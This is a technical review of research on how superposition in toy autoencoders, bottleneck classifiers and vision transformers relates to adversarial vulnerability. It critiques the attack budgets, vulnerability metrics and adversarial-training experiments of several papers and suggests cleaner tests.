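An attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case damage, because a better attack might do more. The analytic and gradient attacks underestimate that damage in different ways.

The analytic attack targets one readout, so an attacker who wants to raise the total error may do better by spreading the perturbation over several outputs that are already wrong. The formula also leaves out the biases. If a bias holds a readout 0.3 below its threshold, a perturbation that raises the readout by 0.2 has no effect on that output. But the analytic attack doesn't need a gradient, so it can find a direction even when gates are closed.

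A gradient attack can miss a perturbation that would open a closed gate, because a closed gate contributes nothing to the gradient. This problem is called gradient masking, and it is why Gorton and Lewis add noise before computing the gradient.

They don't give the size of the noise or say whether it counts towards the budget. If the noise is small, it opens only those gates that are already very close to their thresholds. For example, with 100 unit-length features spread evenly over 20 dimensions, noise of length 0.02 shifts a typical readout by only about 0.004. Noise works better against the other problem described in the previous section, in which a perfect reconstruction makes the gradient of the loss vanish.

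Masking probably matters less in this sweep than in the original experiment. Elhage and colleagues had trouble with inputs for which the output ReLUs were off 99% of the time, whereas a tenth of the features are active even in the sparsest data that Gorton and Lewis used. Each attack can find damage that the other misses, so the rise in vulnerability under both is better evidence than either result alone. Neither paper reports PGD results on toy autoencoders, which would be the obvious check on a one-step attack.

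Neither paper mentions keeping the attacked inputs between 0 and 1, the range of the data. This matters little for dense inputs, because few features are close enough to zero for a small perturbation to make them negative. At a density of 0.1, however, about 90 of the 100 features are exactly zero, and lowering any of them gives a value that never occurs in training. The analytic attack does this whenever row i has a negative entry for an absent feature. In the pentagon, an attack that raises the active output had a gain of 1.58, which fell to 1.09 when such moves were forbidden. Without this restriction, attacks on sparse models rely more on inputs unlike any in the training data.

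### A budget that shrinks with the inputs

Sparse inputs are shorter than dense ones, so a perturbation budget set to a tenth of the average input length shrinks as the sweep moves to sparser inputs. The approximate values below use the root-mean-square length and assume 100 features, each uniform between 0 and 1 when active.

| Density | Active features | Budget ε | Squared budget | Loss if the output is always the average |
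|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 8.3 |
| 0.57 | 57 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 10.9 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 0.29 | 0.083 | 6.8 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.18 | 0.033 | 3.1 |

When the clean error is small, an attack adds a loss of about the squared budget times the squared gain. If the gain stayed the same, this added loss would fall tenfold from the densest model to the sparsest. The choice of budget therefore biases the comparison against the result both papers report.

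It also does so in a second way. Most of the length of a dense input comes from the average value of 0.5 that all its features share, which the biases can reproduce without using the hidden layer. The hidden layer has to carry only the deviation from that average. The budget is 20% of the typical size of that deviation at a density of 1.0, but only about 10% at a density of 0.1.

A fixed budget would have the opposite fault. A perturbation of length 0.58 is a tenth the length of a dense input but almost a third the length of an input at density 0.1. Reporting results for both kinds of budget would show how much of the trend depends on the choice of budget.

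### Vulnerability relative to a dense model

Both papers express vulnerability as a multiple of its value in a model without superposition. Gorton and Lewis use the model trained at a density of 1.0 as this baseline. Neither paper gives the formula, which could be a ratio of losses under attack, of increases in loss, or of percentage increases in loss.

The choice matters because the models' clean losses differ. Suppose two models both have a gain of 1.58, their clean errors have lengths 0.2 and 0.1, and the attack budget is 0.1. The limits in the previous section imply that an attack can raise the first model's loss from 0.040 to at most 0.128, and the second's from 0.010 to at most 0.067. The first model's loss can rise by a larger amount, but it grows by a factor of at most 3.2, compared with 6.7 for the second. Dividing by the clean loss therefore makes a more accurate model look more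 fragile. Superposition improves accuracy on sparse data, so a percentage measure could rise with superposition even if the gain didn't. In a footnote on another toy model, Elhage and colleagues warn that losses at different sparsities aren't comparable because they come from different tasks.

Given the size of their effect, they probably divided the increase in loss by each model's clean loss or by the size of its inputs, rather than plotting the plain increase with the clean input as the target. Their remark about ReLUs that are off 99% of the time suggests that the sweep reached a density of about 1%, where the squared budget is a hundredth of its value for dense inputs. For the plain increase to be three times the dense model's, a model at that density would need an end-to-end gain of at least 10, even if its clean loss were as high as that of a model that always outputs zero. With one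 gate open and unit-length features, a gain of 10 requires about 100 features per dimension. If they divided by clean loss, part of the threefold rise may reflect better accuracy on clean data.

Neither paper makes clear which of the two definitions of attacked loss it uses. Elhage and colleagues don't define theirs, and Gorton and Lewis link no code that would show which one they used. Elimadi (2026) re-ran the same set-up in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* and stated that the target stays fixed at the clean input during the attack, but the earlier papers may have used a different target. If vulnerability is a ratio of percentage increases, the choice of definition could change the baseline by a factor of ten, as it did for the idealised dense model in the previous section.

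### The dip at antipodal pairs

Vulnerability to the gradient attack drops temporarily when the models switch to antipodal pairs. Gorton and Lewis call the dip striking and list it among the findings that need further work. They conjecture that some arrangements of features are more vulnerable than others, so that the total amount of superposition isn't enough to predict vulnerability.

The algebra supports this conjecture, at least for models with the same number of features per dimension. Suppose a model stores 40 features as 20 antipodal pairs, each with its own dimension and zero biases. An attack on one pair doesn't affect the others, so the largest gain is that of a single pair, 1.41, however many pairs have an open gate. Suppose instead that the 40 features are spread evenly over the 20 dimensions, so that each overlaps a little with many others. The gain is still 1.41 if only one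 gate is open, but a perturbation can move several open outputs at once, so the gain rises towards 2 as more gates open. At the densities where pairs form, between 25% and 60% of the features are active, so many gates would be open.

This might also explain why the two attacks give different curves. A correlation of 0.99 leaves little room for a dip under the analytic attack, which targets one output. The gradient attack targets the total error and can better exploit arrangements in which damage spreads. It may therefore raise measured vulnerability less for antipodal models than for models with either more or less superposition. The argument doesn't explain why antipodal models would be less vulnerable than models with less superposition, whose gain should be lower.

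The shrinking budget may contribute. While the models keep their antipodal pairs, the density falls from about 0.59 to 0.25 and the squared budget falls by more than half, so an attack with the same gain adds less than half as much loss. But the budget shrinks in the same way under the analytic attack, so it can't account for the difference between the two curves. Attacking an antipodal model and an evenly spread model on the same inputs, with the same budget, would distinguish between the two explanations.

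### Whether features per dimension measures superposition

Gorton and Lewis define features per dimension as ‖W‖²/n, although they use n for the number of features. With n = 100, a model that stores 20 unit-length features in 20 dimensions would have a value of 0.2 instead of 1. They clearly mean to divide by the hidden dimension, m, because they say that a value above 1 implies superposition, and Elhage and colleagues divide by m. The error may come from their background section, where n is the number of dimensions and k is the number of features.

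A more serious objection is that the measure depends on the scale of the weights. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive constant c multiplies everything after it by c, so a classifier's highest-scoring label stays the same. But the squared norm of those weights rises by a factor of c², so doubling them would quadruple the measured features per dimension even though the network stores the same features.

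The objection is right about such classifiers, but the toy autoencoder can't rescale its weights freely. Its encoder and decoder share W, so doubling W multiplies every readout by four, and the squared error penalises outputs of the wrong size. A feature with its own dimension and a true value of 0.5 would come out as 2. Training therefore keeps the directions of isolated features close to unit length. Features in superposition can vary more in length, as in the pentagon, whose value rose from 2.5 to 3.6 with the same five features.

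Elhage and colleagues also define a measure for individual features that doesn't depend on scale. The dimensionality of feature i is

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)², summing over all j including i

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1. Multiplying W by c multiplies the numerator and the denominator by c², so the ratio doesn't change. An isolated feature has a dimensionality of 1, each member of an antipodal pair has 1/2, and each feature in the pentagon has 2/5 before and after the lengthening.

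Even with tied weights, the squared norm of W has another weakness, which affects the dense baseline. It adds up the strengths of the features, so a total of 20 can come from 20 features at full strength or from 100 features at a fifth of full strength. When all features are equally important and always active, both solutions give nearly the same loss. The gates are then almost always open, and the best the model can do is project each input's deviation from the average onto a 20-dimensional subspace. Because every feature varies by the same amount, the choice of subspace barely affects the loss.

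In a typical subspace, all 100 features have a squared length of around 0.2 and overlap with one another. The coarse measure gives one feature per dimension, but each feature's dimensionality is about 0.2, as if five features shared each dimension. Elhage and colleagues showed dense models that dedicate a dimension to each of the most important features, but their features differed in importance, which makes some subspaces better than others. Elimadi states that models drop most of their features at sparsities of 70% or less, which would favour dedicated dimensions, but gives no results for that range.

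The dense model's largest gain is 1 in either case, so the baseline's vulnerability doesn't depend on which case holds. But a value of one feature per dimension doesn't guarantee that the baseline is free of superposition.

### Other effects of sparsity

A model trained on sparser data represents more features, and having more features to work with might help an attacker regardless of how tightly the model packs them. Neither experiment rules this out, because m stays fixed and a model can't represent more features without packing them more tightly. Doubling n and m together would separate the two effects. According to the algebra, the gain on one output would be the same with 200 features in 40 dimensions as with 100 in 20. If the number of features mattered in itself, the larger model would be more vulnerable.

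The data used to measure vulnerability also change with sparsity. Gorton and Lewis argue that this problem has, if anything, led them to underestimate the relationship between superposition and vulnerability, because sparser inputs activate fewer features and ReLUs, which should make a model more robust.

This is correct for the gates, since fewer open gates mean a smaller gain, and the shrinking budget pushes in the same direction. But the argument leaves out the clean loss. If vulnerability was measured as a percentage increase, the lower clean loss of sparse models would raise the result, and without the formula it's hard to say which effect is larger.

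The comparison is cleaner at a density of 4/7, where a model that gives 20 features a dimension each has the same clean loss as one that stores 20 antipodal pairs, about 8.7 summed over outputs. An experimenter could set the weights of both models by hand and attack them on the same inputs with the same budget. Any difference in sensitivity would then come from how the models store their features. With the clean input as the target, the predicted gains are 1 and 1.41, so an attack would add at least twice as much loss to the second model where the gates stay fixed. It would add more on inputs where both members of a pair are active, because the attacker could enlarge an existing interference error.

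Neither paper reports this comparison. As a different check, Gorton and Lewis train further models on attacked inputs at the same densities. These models have less superposition than the originals, although the underlying data are the same, and they show the same upward trend. However, adversarial training may also change other properties that affect sensitivity.

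## Toy autoencoders trained to resist attack

Vulnerability rose when the sparsity sweeps increased superposition. The reverse experiment keeps the data fixed, trains the autoencoder to withstand attacks, and checks whether superposition falls. Superposition lowers the loss on clean inputs, so reducing it worsens the fit to those inputs. If interference had nothing to do with adversarial damage, reducing superposition would not make the network more robust.

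### How large the attacks have to be

Elhage and colleagues briefly tried adversarial training in 2022. To save compute, they used their analytic attack against one randomly chosen feature instead of searching for the most damaging target. Superposition fell, but eliminating it required training against attacks with 80% of the input's length. They found this unsatisfying and suggested that stronger attacks might work better, but didn't pursue it.

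A rough calculation suggests why the attacks had to be so large. It compares two models of 100 features in 20 dimensions at a density of 0.1, one that stores 20 antipodal pairs and one that gives 20 features a dimension each. The clean loss is about 0.55 lower with the pairs, but an attack can add 2ε² to the loss instead of ε². If clean and attacked inputs have equal weight in training, the extra ε² raises the training loss by ½ε². When ε is a tenth of the typical input length, this increase is about 0.017, roughly a thirtieth of the reduction in clean loss. The increase matches the reduction only when ε reaches about 57% of the typical input length.

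This estimate leaves out the extra damage on inputs where both members of a pair are active, and Elhage and colleagues don't give the settings needed to repeat it for their models. Still, it gives a threshold of the same order of magnitude as theirs. An attack on a random feature does less damage than the best attack, which would raise the threshold. The estimate also implies that training against small attacks should reduce superposition without eliminating it.

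### Training against a tenth of the input length

Gorton and Lewis did the fuller experiment, training new models over the same range of densities as their sweep, with half the loss from clean inputs and half from attacked ones. The attack was again one gradient step after a little noise, this time with a budget of 10% of each input's length. They trained for 150,000 steps, explaining that adversarial training usually runs longer than standard training. They don't give the length of the standard runs, so the two sets of models may also differ in how long they were trained.

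At a given sparsity, the adversarially trained models had fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable. Gorton and Lewis also compared one robust model with one standard model. In the standard model, a clean input activated a few features with little interference between them, while an attacked input activated many interfering features. In the robust model, clean and attacked inputs produced similarly sparse patterns. The mean off-diagonal entry of WᵀW, which is the average interference between two features, was about twice as large in the standard model.

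Gorton and Lewis drew each model as a graph in which the thickness of the line between two features showed their squared inner product. Robust and standard models trained at the same sparsity had very similar geometry, yet the robust models were often more robust than their features per dimension would predict. Gorton and Lewis again point to differences between arrangements to explain the extra robustness, but that is hard to reconcile with how similar the arrangements looked.

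### Shrinking the weights

Shorter feature directions would account for both findings. When a gate is open, the toy autoencoder's output j is a linear regression of xⱼ on the whole input, with row j of WᵀW as its coefficients. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020) shows that the worst L2 attack on a linear regression points along the coefficient vector, uses the whole budget, and takes whichever sign enlarges the existing error. For output j, the attacked error is therefore

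(|rⱼ| + ε · length of row j)²

Adversarial training can reduce this sensitivity by shortening the row. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, 2023) shows that, given a suitable budget and symmetric data, adversarial training can be equivalent to ridge regression or the lasso, two standard methods that shrink coefficients. The equivalence doesn't carry over exactly to a toy autoencoder, which can't choose its rows freely because they all come from the same W, but shrinkage is still the obvious effect to look for.

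Suppose a model keeps all 100 features evenly spread over 20 dimensions but reduces their squared length from 1 to 0.8. Its features-per-dimension measure falls from 5 to 4, and its gain with one gate open falls from 2.24 to 1.79. A model with 80 unit-length features also has 4 features per dimension, but its gain is 2. The measure therefore understates the shrunken model's robustness. Since every angle is unchanged, the shrunken model's graph has the same pattern with thinner lines.

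The halved interference doesn't identify the cause either, because shortening the feature vectors or dropping some features could produce it. If Gorton and Lewis averaged absolute values, halving every squared length would halve the average. If they averaged squares, reducing every squared length to 0.71 of its original value would be enough. Dropping about a quarter of 100 evenly spread features would also halve the average, because every dropped feature removes all its overlaps with the others.

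Other explanations for the surplus don't involve W. More negative biases keep more gates closed, and features per dimension doesn't include the biases. Adversarial training also tends to raise the clean loss, so if Gorton and Lewis measured vulnerability as a percentage increase in loss, the robust models would score better partly because their clean loss was higher. The main results also come from testing the robust models with the same kind of one-step attack used in their training. A model can learn to resist that attack without becoming equally resistant to a stronger one. Attacking both sets of models with PGD would show how much of the surplus remains.

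### Which features disappear

Elimadi, an independent researcher, proposes that robust models have less superposition because they represent fewer features, and that they drop a particular kind of feature. The experiments use the same 100 features and 20 dimensions, at sparsities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.90. At every sparsity, the adversarially trained model had fewer features per dimension and dropped more features than the standard model.

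The agreement across the sweep is limited support, partly because Elimadi chose the range of sparsities where the adversarially trained model consistently drops more features. At sparsities of 0.98 and above, both models keep every feature. A feature counts as dropped only if its direction is shorter than 0.01, so the count excludes features that have shrunk but not nearly vanished. A feature with a direction of length 0.1 still counts as represented, although that direction alone would reconstruct only 1% of the feature's value.

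The data also differ slightly from the data in the earlier experiments. Elimadi draws each value between 0 and 1 and sets it to zero unless it exceeds the sparsity S, so when S is 0.9, every active value lies between 0.9 and 1. Features that are either off or almost fully on suit arrangements like the lengthened pentagon, which distorts intermediate values.

Even so, the count suggests that some of the fall in features per dimension comes from features that disappear altogether. (Elimadi also reports a fall in "representational power", but this is the squared norm of W, which is 20 times features per dimension, so it is the same result on another scale.)

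Elimadi attributes the dropping to a distinction between robust and non-robust features, but the data in this first experiment don't contain two such classes. Every feature has the same distribution and the same weight in the loss, so none is more robust than another until training has placed it somewhere. A better candidate explanation, which Elimadi sets aside, is a trade-off between a feature's value and the interference it causes.

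### Robust and non-robust features

The distinction between robust and non-robust features comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). There, a feature is any function from the input to a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. In a problem with two labels, +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label. It is robust if it still correlates after an attacker has changed the input, within the budget, to make the correlation as low as possible. A useful, non-robust feature helps the classifier on clean inputs, but an attacker can change the input so that the feature misleads it.

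Two experiments on images support the idea that ordinary classifiers depend on such features. In the first, Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained classifier to build a new training set that retained mainly the features this classifier used. A new network trained on that set in the standard way was accurate on ordinary test images and fairly robust. In the second, they added small perturbations that made a standard classifier assign each image to another class, and labelled the image with that class. The labels look wrong to a person, but a network trained only on these images was accurate on ordinary, correctly labelled ones, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that do predict the class.

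Gorton and Lewis suggest another explanation for the second experiment, that a perturbation encodes interfering combinations of useful circuits, from which a new network can learn. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial examples don't exploit non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these examples adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of one particular set of weights.

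Elimadi applies the distinction to the toy autoencoder by drawing on Li and Li's *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024). Li and Li analyse an image classifier in which each class has a strong feature that appears in a few patches of the image and a weak feature that appears in many. They prove that standard training mainly learns the weak features, while adversarial training suppresses them and strengthens the strong ones. All their features are orthogonal, so in their theory robust training discards weak features without any superposition.

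In the toy version, Elimadi multiplied 30 randomly chosen features by 6.0 and labeled them robust, and multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 and labeled them non-robust. At all four sparsities, adversarial training dropped all of the 70 non-robust features and only those. Standard training dropped no features at sparsities of 0.88 and 0.90.

### Whether the 70 features could have survived

The scaling may have nearly guaranteed an exact match at every sparsity, so the match may be weaker evidence than it looks. A strong feature is 30 times as large as a weak one, so ignoring it adds 900 times as much squared error as ignoring a weak one. Together, the 70 weak features account for about 0.26% of the data's squared magnitude.

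The attack budget is a tenth of the average input length, which comes almost entirely from the strong features. Under Elimadi's data recipe, the budget is about 0.94 at a sparsity of 0.90 and 1.36 at 0.78, while no weak feature exceeds 0.2. The attacker can therefore change a weak feature by five to seven times its largest value. The budget is also about twice the combined length of all the active weak features. In Li and Li's theory, by contrast, the budget is of the same order as the weak feature.

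The costs and benefits at a sparsity of 0.90 are easy to estimate:

- Reconstructing all 70 weak features perfectly would lower the clean loss by at most 0.23, compared with always outputting their averages.
- Storing 100 unit-length features evenly in 20 dimensions, instead of only the 30 strong ones, raises the squared gain on an output from 1.5 to 5. An attack can then add about 3.1 more to the loss, or 1.5 after the equal weighting of clean and attacked inputs.

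On these figures, the weak features add more than six times as much loss as they could remove. In the earlier comparison, with equally scaled features and the same relative budget, the 20 pairs removed over thirty times as much loss as they added. Most of this reversal comes from the scaling, although the arrangements also differ.

Elimadi's labels can be justified by adapting the definition of Ilyas and colleagues to ask whether a feature still correlates with its own clean value under attack. For a feature that is either 0 or a, the correlation remains if the attack budget is less than a/2. By that test, the 70 weak features are non-robust and the 30 strong ones are robust. But any budget between about 0.1 and 2.3 gives the same labels at all four sparsities. Also, non-robust features were originally interesting because they are very useful on clean data, but here a network loses almost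 nothing by ignoring the weak features.

A dropped non-robust feature still contributes to the attacked loss through the error of not reconstructing it, so Elimadi's argument that dropping the feature removes its contribution isn't quite right. The error is negligible only because the feature is so small.

A budget of 0.05 would make a better test because all 100 features would then be robust by the adapted definition. If adversarial training still dropped the weak features, their low value would be the more likely reason. Weighting each error by the feature's importance, as Elhage and colleagues do, could also cancel the 900-to-1 ratio and leave only the difference in robustness.

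### Interference after the features have gone

Elimadi's second argument is that the dropped features had harmful interference. The printed formula for interference starts from WWᵀ, a 20-by-20 matrix that compares hidden units, but comparing features requires WᵀW, which is 100 by 100. This is probably a slip, since the text describes adding up each column's interference with the other columns, and WWᵀ couldn't give a value for each of 100 features. The appendix includes only the data-generating code, so it doesn't show which matrix the experiments used.

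Even if Elimadi used WᵀW, the results don't support the paper's conclusion. After scaling every direction to length 1, Elimadi adds up each feature's inner products with all the others. Retained features have totals near −1, and dropped ones have totals between 0 and 2. Elimadi takes −1 as a sign of antipodal pairs, but any set of unit vectors that sums to zero gives each member a total of exactly −1. In a regular pentagon, for example, each feature has two neighbours at 0.31 and two opposite features at −0.81, which add up to −1. A total near −1 therefore shows that the directions balance, which they can do in many arrangements.

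The scaling also distorts the figures for dropped features. Their directions are shorter than 0.01, so they cause almost no interference in the trained network. Once they are scaled to length 1, their figures depend on which way these tiny vectors happen to point. Arbitrary directions would have totals of about 0 on average, so part of the gap between retained and dropped features would appear even if interference had no effect on which features were dropped. To show that harmful interference causes a feature to disappear, one would have to measure the interference early in training, while the feature still has some length.

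### What the two interventions show about cause

Gorton and Lewis describe the two experiments together as evidence that superposition and robustness each affect the other. But the first experiment changes the data, and the second changes the training objective. In both cases, training then produces new weights and biases, which determine both superposition and robustness, so neither experiment changes one of these properties alone.

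In the sparsity sweep, sparsity might have caused both superposition and vulnerability. In the second experiment, adversarial training lowers both while the clean data stay the same, so sparsity can't be the whole explanation for the link between them. Together with the mechanism derived from the algebra, this makes a strong case that interference contributes to adversarial damage in this model.

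The experiments show less about how the robust models became robust. Suppose a standard model stores 40 unit-length features spread evenly over 20 dimensions, with all gates open. Three different changes would each reduce its largest gain from 2 to about 1.4.

| Change | Features kept | Features per dimension | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 2 | 2 |
| Drop 12 features and respread the rest | 28 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
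| Reduce every squared length to 0.7 | 40 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Rearrange into 20 antipodal pairs, one gate open in each | 40 | 2 | 1.41 |

Features per dimension doesn't distinguish the second row from the third, and it doesn't capture the fourth at all. Only dropping features reduces superposition in the ordinary sense of storing fewer things in the same space. Shrinking the weights would make even a model without superposition less sensitive. Elimadi's counts favour the first change, and the similar graphs are evidence against a large rearrangement. Shrinkage would produce surplus robustness like this, so a mixture of changes seems likely.

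Someone with the trained models could separate these explanations fairly easily. They could divide the squared norm of W by the number of represented features to get the features' average squared length, which would show whether the features shrank. They could also scale down a standard model's weights until its squared norm matches that of its robust counterpart, refit the biases, and attack both models. If the scaled model were equally robust, shrinkage would be enough to explain the result. Neither paper reports such a test.

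The fall in superposition may also be specific to this kind of model. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition in other networks, and that its effect there depends on how complex the task is relative to the network's capacity.

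## Bottleneck classifiers: predicting the attack from the geometry

The toy autoencoder experiments relate two summary numbers, features per dimension and vulnerability. A stricter test of the interference account is to predict which inputs the attack changes and by how much. A classifier with a narrow hidden layer suits this test because it fails when one class's score overtakes another's, so the best attack has a short formula. Researchers can compare the attack this formula predicts with the one that a search such as PGD finds.

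Stevinson and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML. They posted a first version in October 2025 under another title, with some different experiments.

### The argmax task

Each input consists of k blocks of numbers, one block per class, and the correct label is the class whose block has the largest sum. A linear encoder compresses the input into m dimensions, and a linear decoder turns the hidden vector into one score per class:

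h = Wx

z_c = v_c·h

W is the m-by-n encoder matrix as before, but n is now the number of input coordinates, and v_c is the direction along which the decoder reads class c. The model predicts the class with the highest score. Training minimises cross-entropy, which penalises giving the correct class a low probability. After training, the encoder columns within a block all point in nearly the same direction, and the decoder reads the class along that direction too, much as in the toy autoencoder.

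Because a rule determines the label, every attacked input also has a correct label. An attack succeeds only if it changes the prediction without changing the correct label. This avoids the ambiguity over the target that affects the toy autoencoder results.

### The best attack

Suppose an attacker wants an input of class s to be read as class t. The quantity to increase is the margin z_t − z_s. Adding δ to the input changes h by Wδ, so

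change in margin = (v_t − v_s)·Wδ = δ·Wᵀ(v_t − v_s)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ε times the length of Wᵀ(v_t − v_s), and it reaches that value when δ points in the same direction. The best L2 attack is therefore

δ = ε Wᵀ(v_t − v_s) / |Wᵀ(v_t − v_s)|

The attacker wants to move h along v_t − v_s, the difference between the target and source class directions. W is the encoder Jacobian, so its transpose converts that movement into changes to the input. Coordinate i changes in proportion to wᵢ·(v_t − v_s), its interference with the target minus its interference with the source.

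For example, take six classes with one input each, and unit directions at the corners of a hexagon. To turn class 1 into its neighbour, class 2, the best attack changes the six inputs in the proportions

(−0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1)

The largest changes are to classes 3 and 6, which are neither the source nor the target. If class 1 is fully active and the others are absent, a perturbation of length 0.29 is enough to make the scores of classes 1 and 2 equal. The input for class 1 is still 0.92 and no other input exceeds 0.17, so class 1 is still clearly the correct label.

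With six orthogonal directions, the best attack lowers class 1 and raises class 2 by equal amounts and leaves the other classes unchanged. It needs a length of 0.71, at which point both inputs equal 0.5. The prediction and the correct label change together, so there is no adversarial example.

The difference has two causes. If unit directions form a tight frame with F features per dimension, and d is the distance between the two class directions, the best attack changes the margin by ε·d·√F. The margin it has to overcome on a fully active, isolated class is d²/2. The required budget is therefore

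ε = d / (2√F)

Packing more classes into the same space reduces d, because neighbouring directions move closer together, and increases F. Both changes lower the required budget.

### Whether a search finds the predicted attack

Stevinson and colleagues ran untargeted PGD attacks on each trained model. For each successful attack, they calculated the best attack toward the class it had reached and compared the actual attack with this prediction. An independent 2026 replication repeated the comparison with new code and added random perturbations that happened to fool the model. The values below are cosine similarities with the predicted attack, where 1 means the same direction.

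| Classes | Dimensions | PGD, original | PGD, replication | Random perturbations that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.21 |

The last column is a better baseline than arbitrary random perturbations, which have a similarity near zero. Any perturbation that fools the model must move the margin in the right direction, so it must partly resemble the best attack. With six classes, this requirement alone produces a similarity of 0.64. The 90-class result (0.92 against a baseline of 0.21) is therefore more informative than the six-class result of 0.97. The replicators attribute their higher values to running PGD until it reached the best perturbation it could find, whereas the original attack stopped once the prediction changed.

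Some agreement was inevitable, because the model is linear. For an input of class s, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

Wᵀ Σ p_c (v_c − v_s), summing over all classes c other than s

where p_c is the probability the model gives to class c. PGD therefore follows a weighted average of the best attacks towards all the other classes, and settles on one target as that class's probability grows. Competition between several plausible targets could also explain why the original attack, which stopped early, matched the prediction least closely with 90 classes.

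The same formula applies whether or not the classes overlap. The replicators confirmed this by attacking models with a dimension for every class. PGD still found the predicted perturbation, but the perturbation didn't produce an adversarial example. A high cosine similarity thus shows that the formula is correct and that PGD works, but not that superposition caused the vulnerability. The replicators found more useful evidence for that by comparing pairs of classes. In models with superposition, attacks succeeded more often between pairs with greater interference.

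### Taking superposition away

In the first version of the paper, Stevinson and colleagues trained models that gave each class its own orthogonal direction, and found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts at any budget. They also trained models in which one class had to stay orthogonal to the others, while the others could overlap with each other. Attacks between the other classes left that class's inputs unchanged, as the formula requires.

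Shrinking the hidden layer would increase superposition but also reduce the model's capacity. To separate these effects, the experiment kept the hidden layer at two dimensions and increased the number of classes. Clean accuracy stayed above 99%, while robust accuracy, the percentage of inputs still classified correctly under attack, fell sharply.

| Classes in two dimensions | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
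|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 62.9% |
| 8 | 56.3% | 24.9% |

For four classes, the robust accuracy of 99.4% at a budget of 0.5 can't be the true worst case, because that budget allows every attack that a budget of 0.1 allows, and accuracy at 0.1 was only 88.1%. One possible reason is that PGD overshoots at the larger budget and changes the correct label too, so the attack no longer counts. These figures are therefore upper limits on robust accuracy.

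The replication found the same fall, though some values differed. With five dimensions and ten classes, the replicators measured a robust accuracy of 70.5%, compared with 87.2% in the original paper. They ran PGD with random starting points, larger steps and five restarts, which the paper describes but its released code omits. With two dimensions and six classes, their models were more robust than the originals (50.4% compared with 31.0%), and they attribute this to training four times as long.

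These controls are good evidence for the conclusion that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but the conclusion needs one qualification. Three classes fit in two dimensions at the corners of an equilateral triangle. They are in superposition, since three directions can't be orthogonal in a plane, and every pair has an inner product of −0.5. But the difference between two scores is then

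z_t − z_s = 1.5 (x_t − x_s)

The third class interferes equally with both scores, so its effect cancels and the model always predicts the largest input. An attacker therefore can't change the prediction without changing the correct label. The same is true of k classes in k − 1 dimensions if every pair has the same inner product, an arrangement called a simplex. In this task, vulnerability requires interference that differs between classes. Such interference is unavoidable only when there are at least two more classes than dimensions. The control went from two classes directly to four, so it skipped the triangle.

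Stevinson and colleagues do not claim that superposition is necessary for adversarial vulnerability. The first version of their paper includes a counterexample, a network trained to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number P. The network represents each number by sines and cosines at a few frequencies, and these features are orthogonal. PGD still fooled it with a perturbation of length 0.17. The perturbations PGD found were waves at the same frequencies. A perturbation built by hand from such waves needed a length of 0.22, while changing a single input needed 0.97.

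None of these attacks worked on networks that had learned different frequencies. Certified training, which aims to guarantee correct answers within a chosen perturbation budget, raised robust accuracy from 0% to 85% at an L∞ budget of 0.005. Larger attacks still succeeded, using the same frequencies. Orthogonal features therefore don't protect a network whose later calculations depend on the exact values of those features.

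### Attacks that work on several models

Attacks designed for one network often fool another, and the formula gives a possible reason. Suppose a second model's geometry is the first's rotated by a matrix Q, so that its encoder is QW and its class directions are Qv_c. Its best attack points along

(QW)ᵀ(Qv_t − Qv_s) = WᵀQᵀQ(v_t − v_s) = Wᵀ(v_t − v_s)

which is the same direction as before. The two networks can have completely different weights and still share their best attacks, provided that the angles and lengths match.

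Whether training leads to matching angles depends on the data. When classes are active independently, no order of classes around the hexagon gives a lower loss than any other. Six classes have 60 different orders, not counting rotations and reflections, so two models would rarely learn the same one. Correlations between classes make the loss depend on the order. In one of the settings, classes with neighbouring index numbers tend to be active together, which pushes every model towards the same arrangement.

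Stevinson and colleagues compared the geometry of independently trained models with six classes in two dimensions. The similarity between models was 0.18 when the classes were independent, 0.47 when they were correlated in pairs, and 0.92 when all six were correlated. As the similarity increased, the share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98%. The replication found the same trend but different values for the correlated data.

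The replicators then varied how often the members of a pair were active together. With enough dimensions, the two members stayed close to orthogonal. When dimensions were scarce and the pairing became strong, each pair collapsed onto a shared direction, so the whole set had about three directions. Elhage and colleagues had seen a similar collapse in the toy autoencoder.

In a collapsed pair, the distance d between the two class directions is almost zero, so a perturbation barely changes the margin between them. But the clean margin is almost zero too, so the model can hardly tell the two classes apart even without an attack. Errors between them are therefore weak evidence of adversarial sensitivity, and robust accuracy pooled over all pairs of classes may partly reflect this confusion.

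### Vision transformers with a bottleneck

Real image classifiers have no labelled blocks of inputs, but their classes are known. Stevinson and colleagues therefore added a linear bottleneck just before the output of a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. They used the small-image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which have 10, 100 and 200 classes. For STL-10, which has 10 classes but only 5,000 labelled training images, they used a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, instead.

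The first version trained only the bottleneck and kept the transformer's weights fixed. As the bottleneck narrowed from 10 dimensions to 2 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 81% to 54%. The share of correctly classified images that remained correct after an attack with an L∞ budget of 0.01 fell from 82% to 62%. This was the expected pattern, but each PGD step was as large as the whole budget, which may have weakened the attack.

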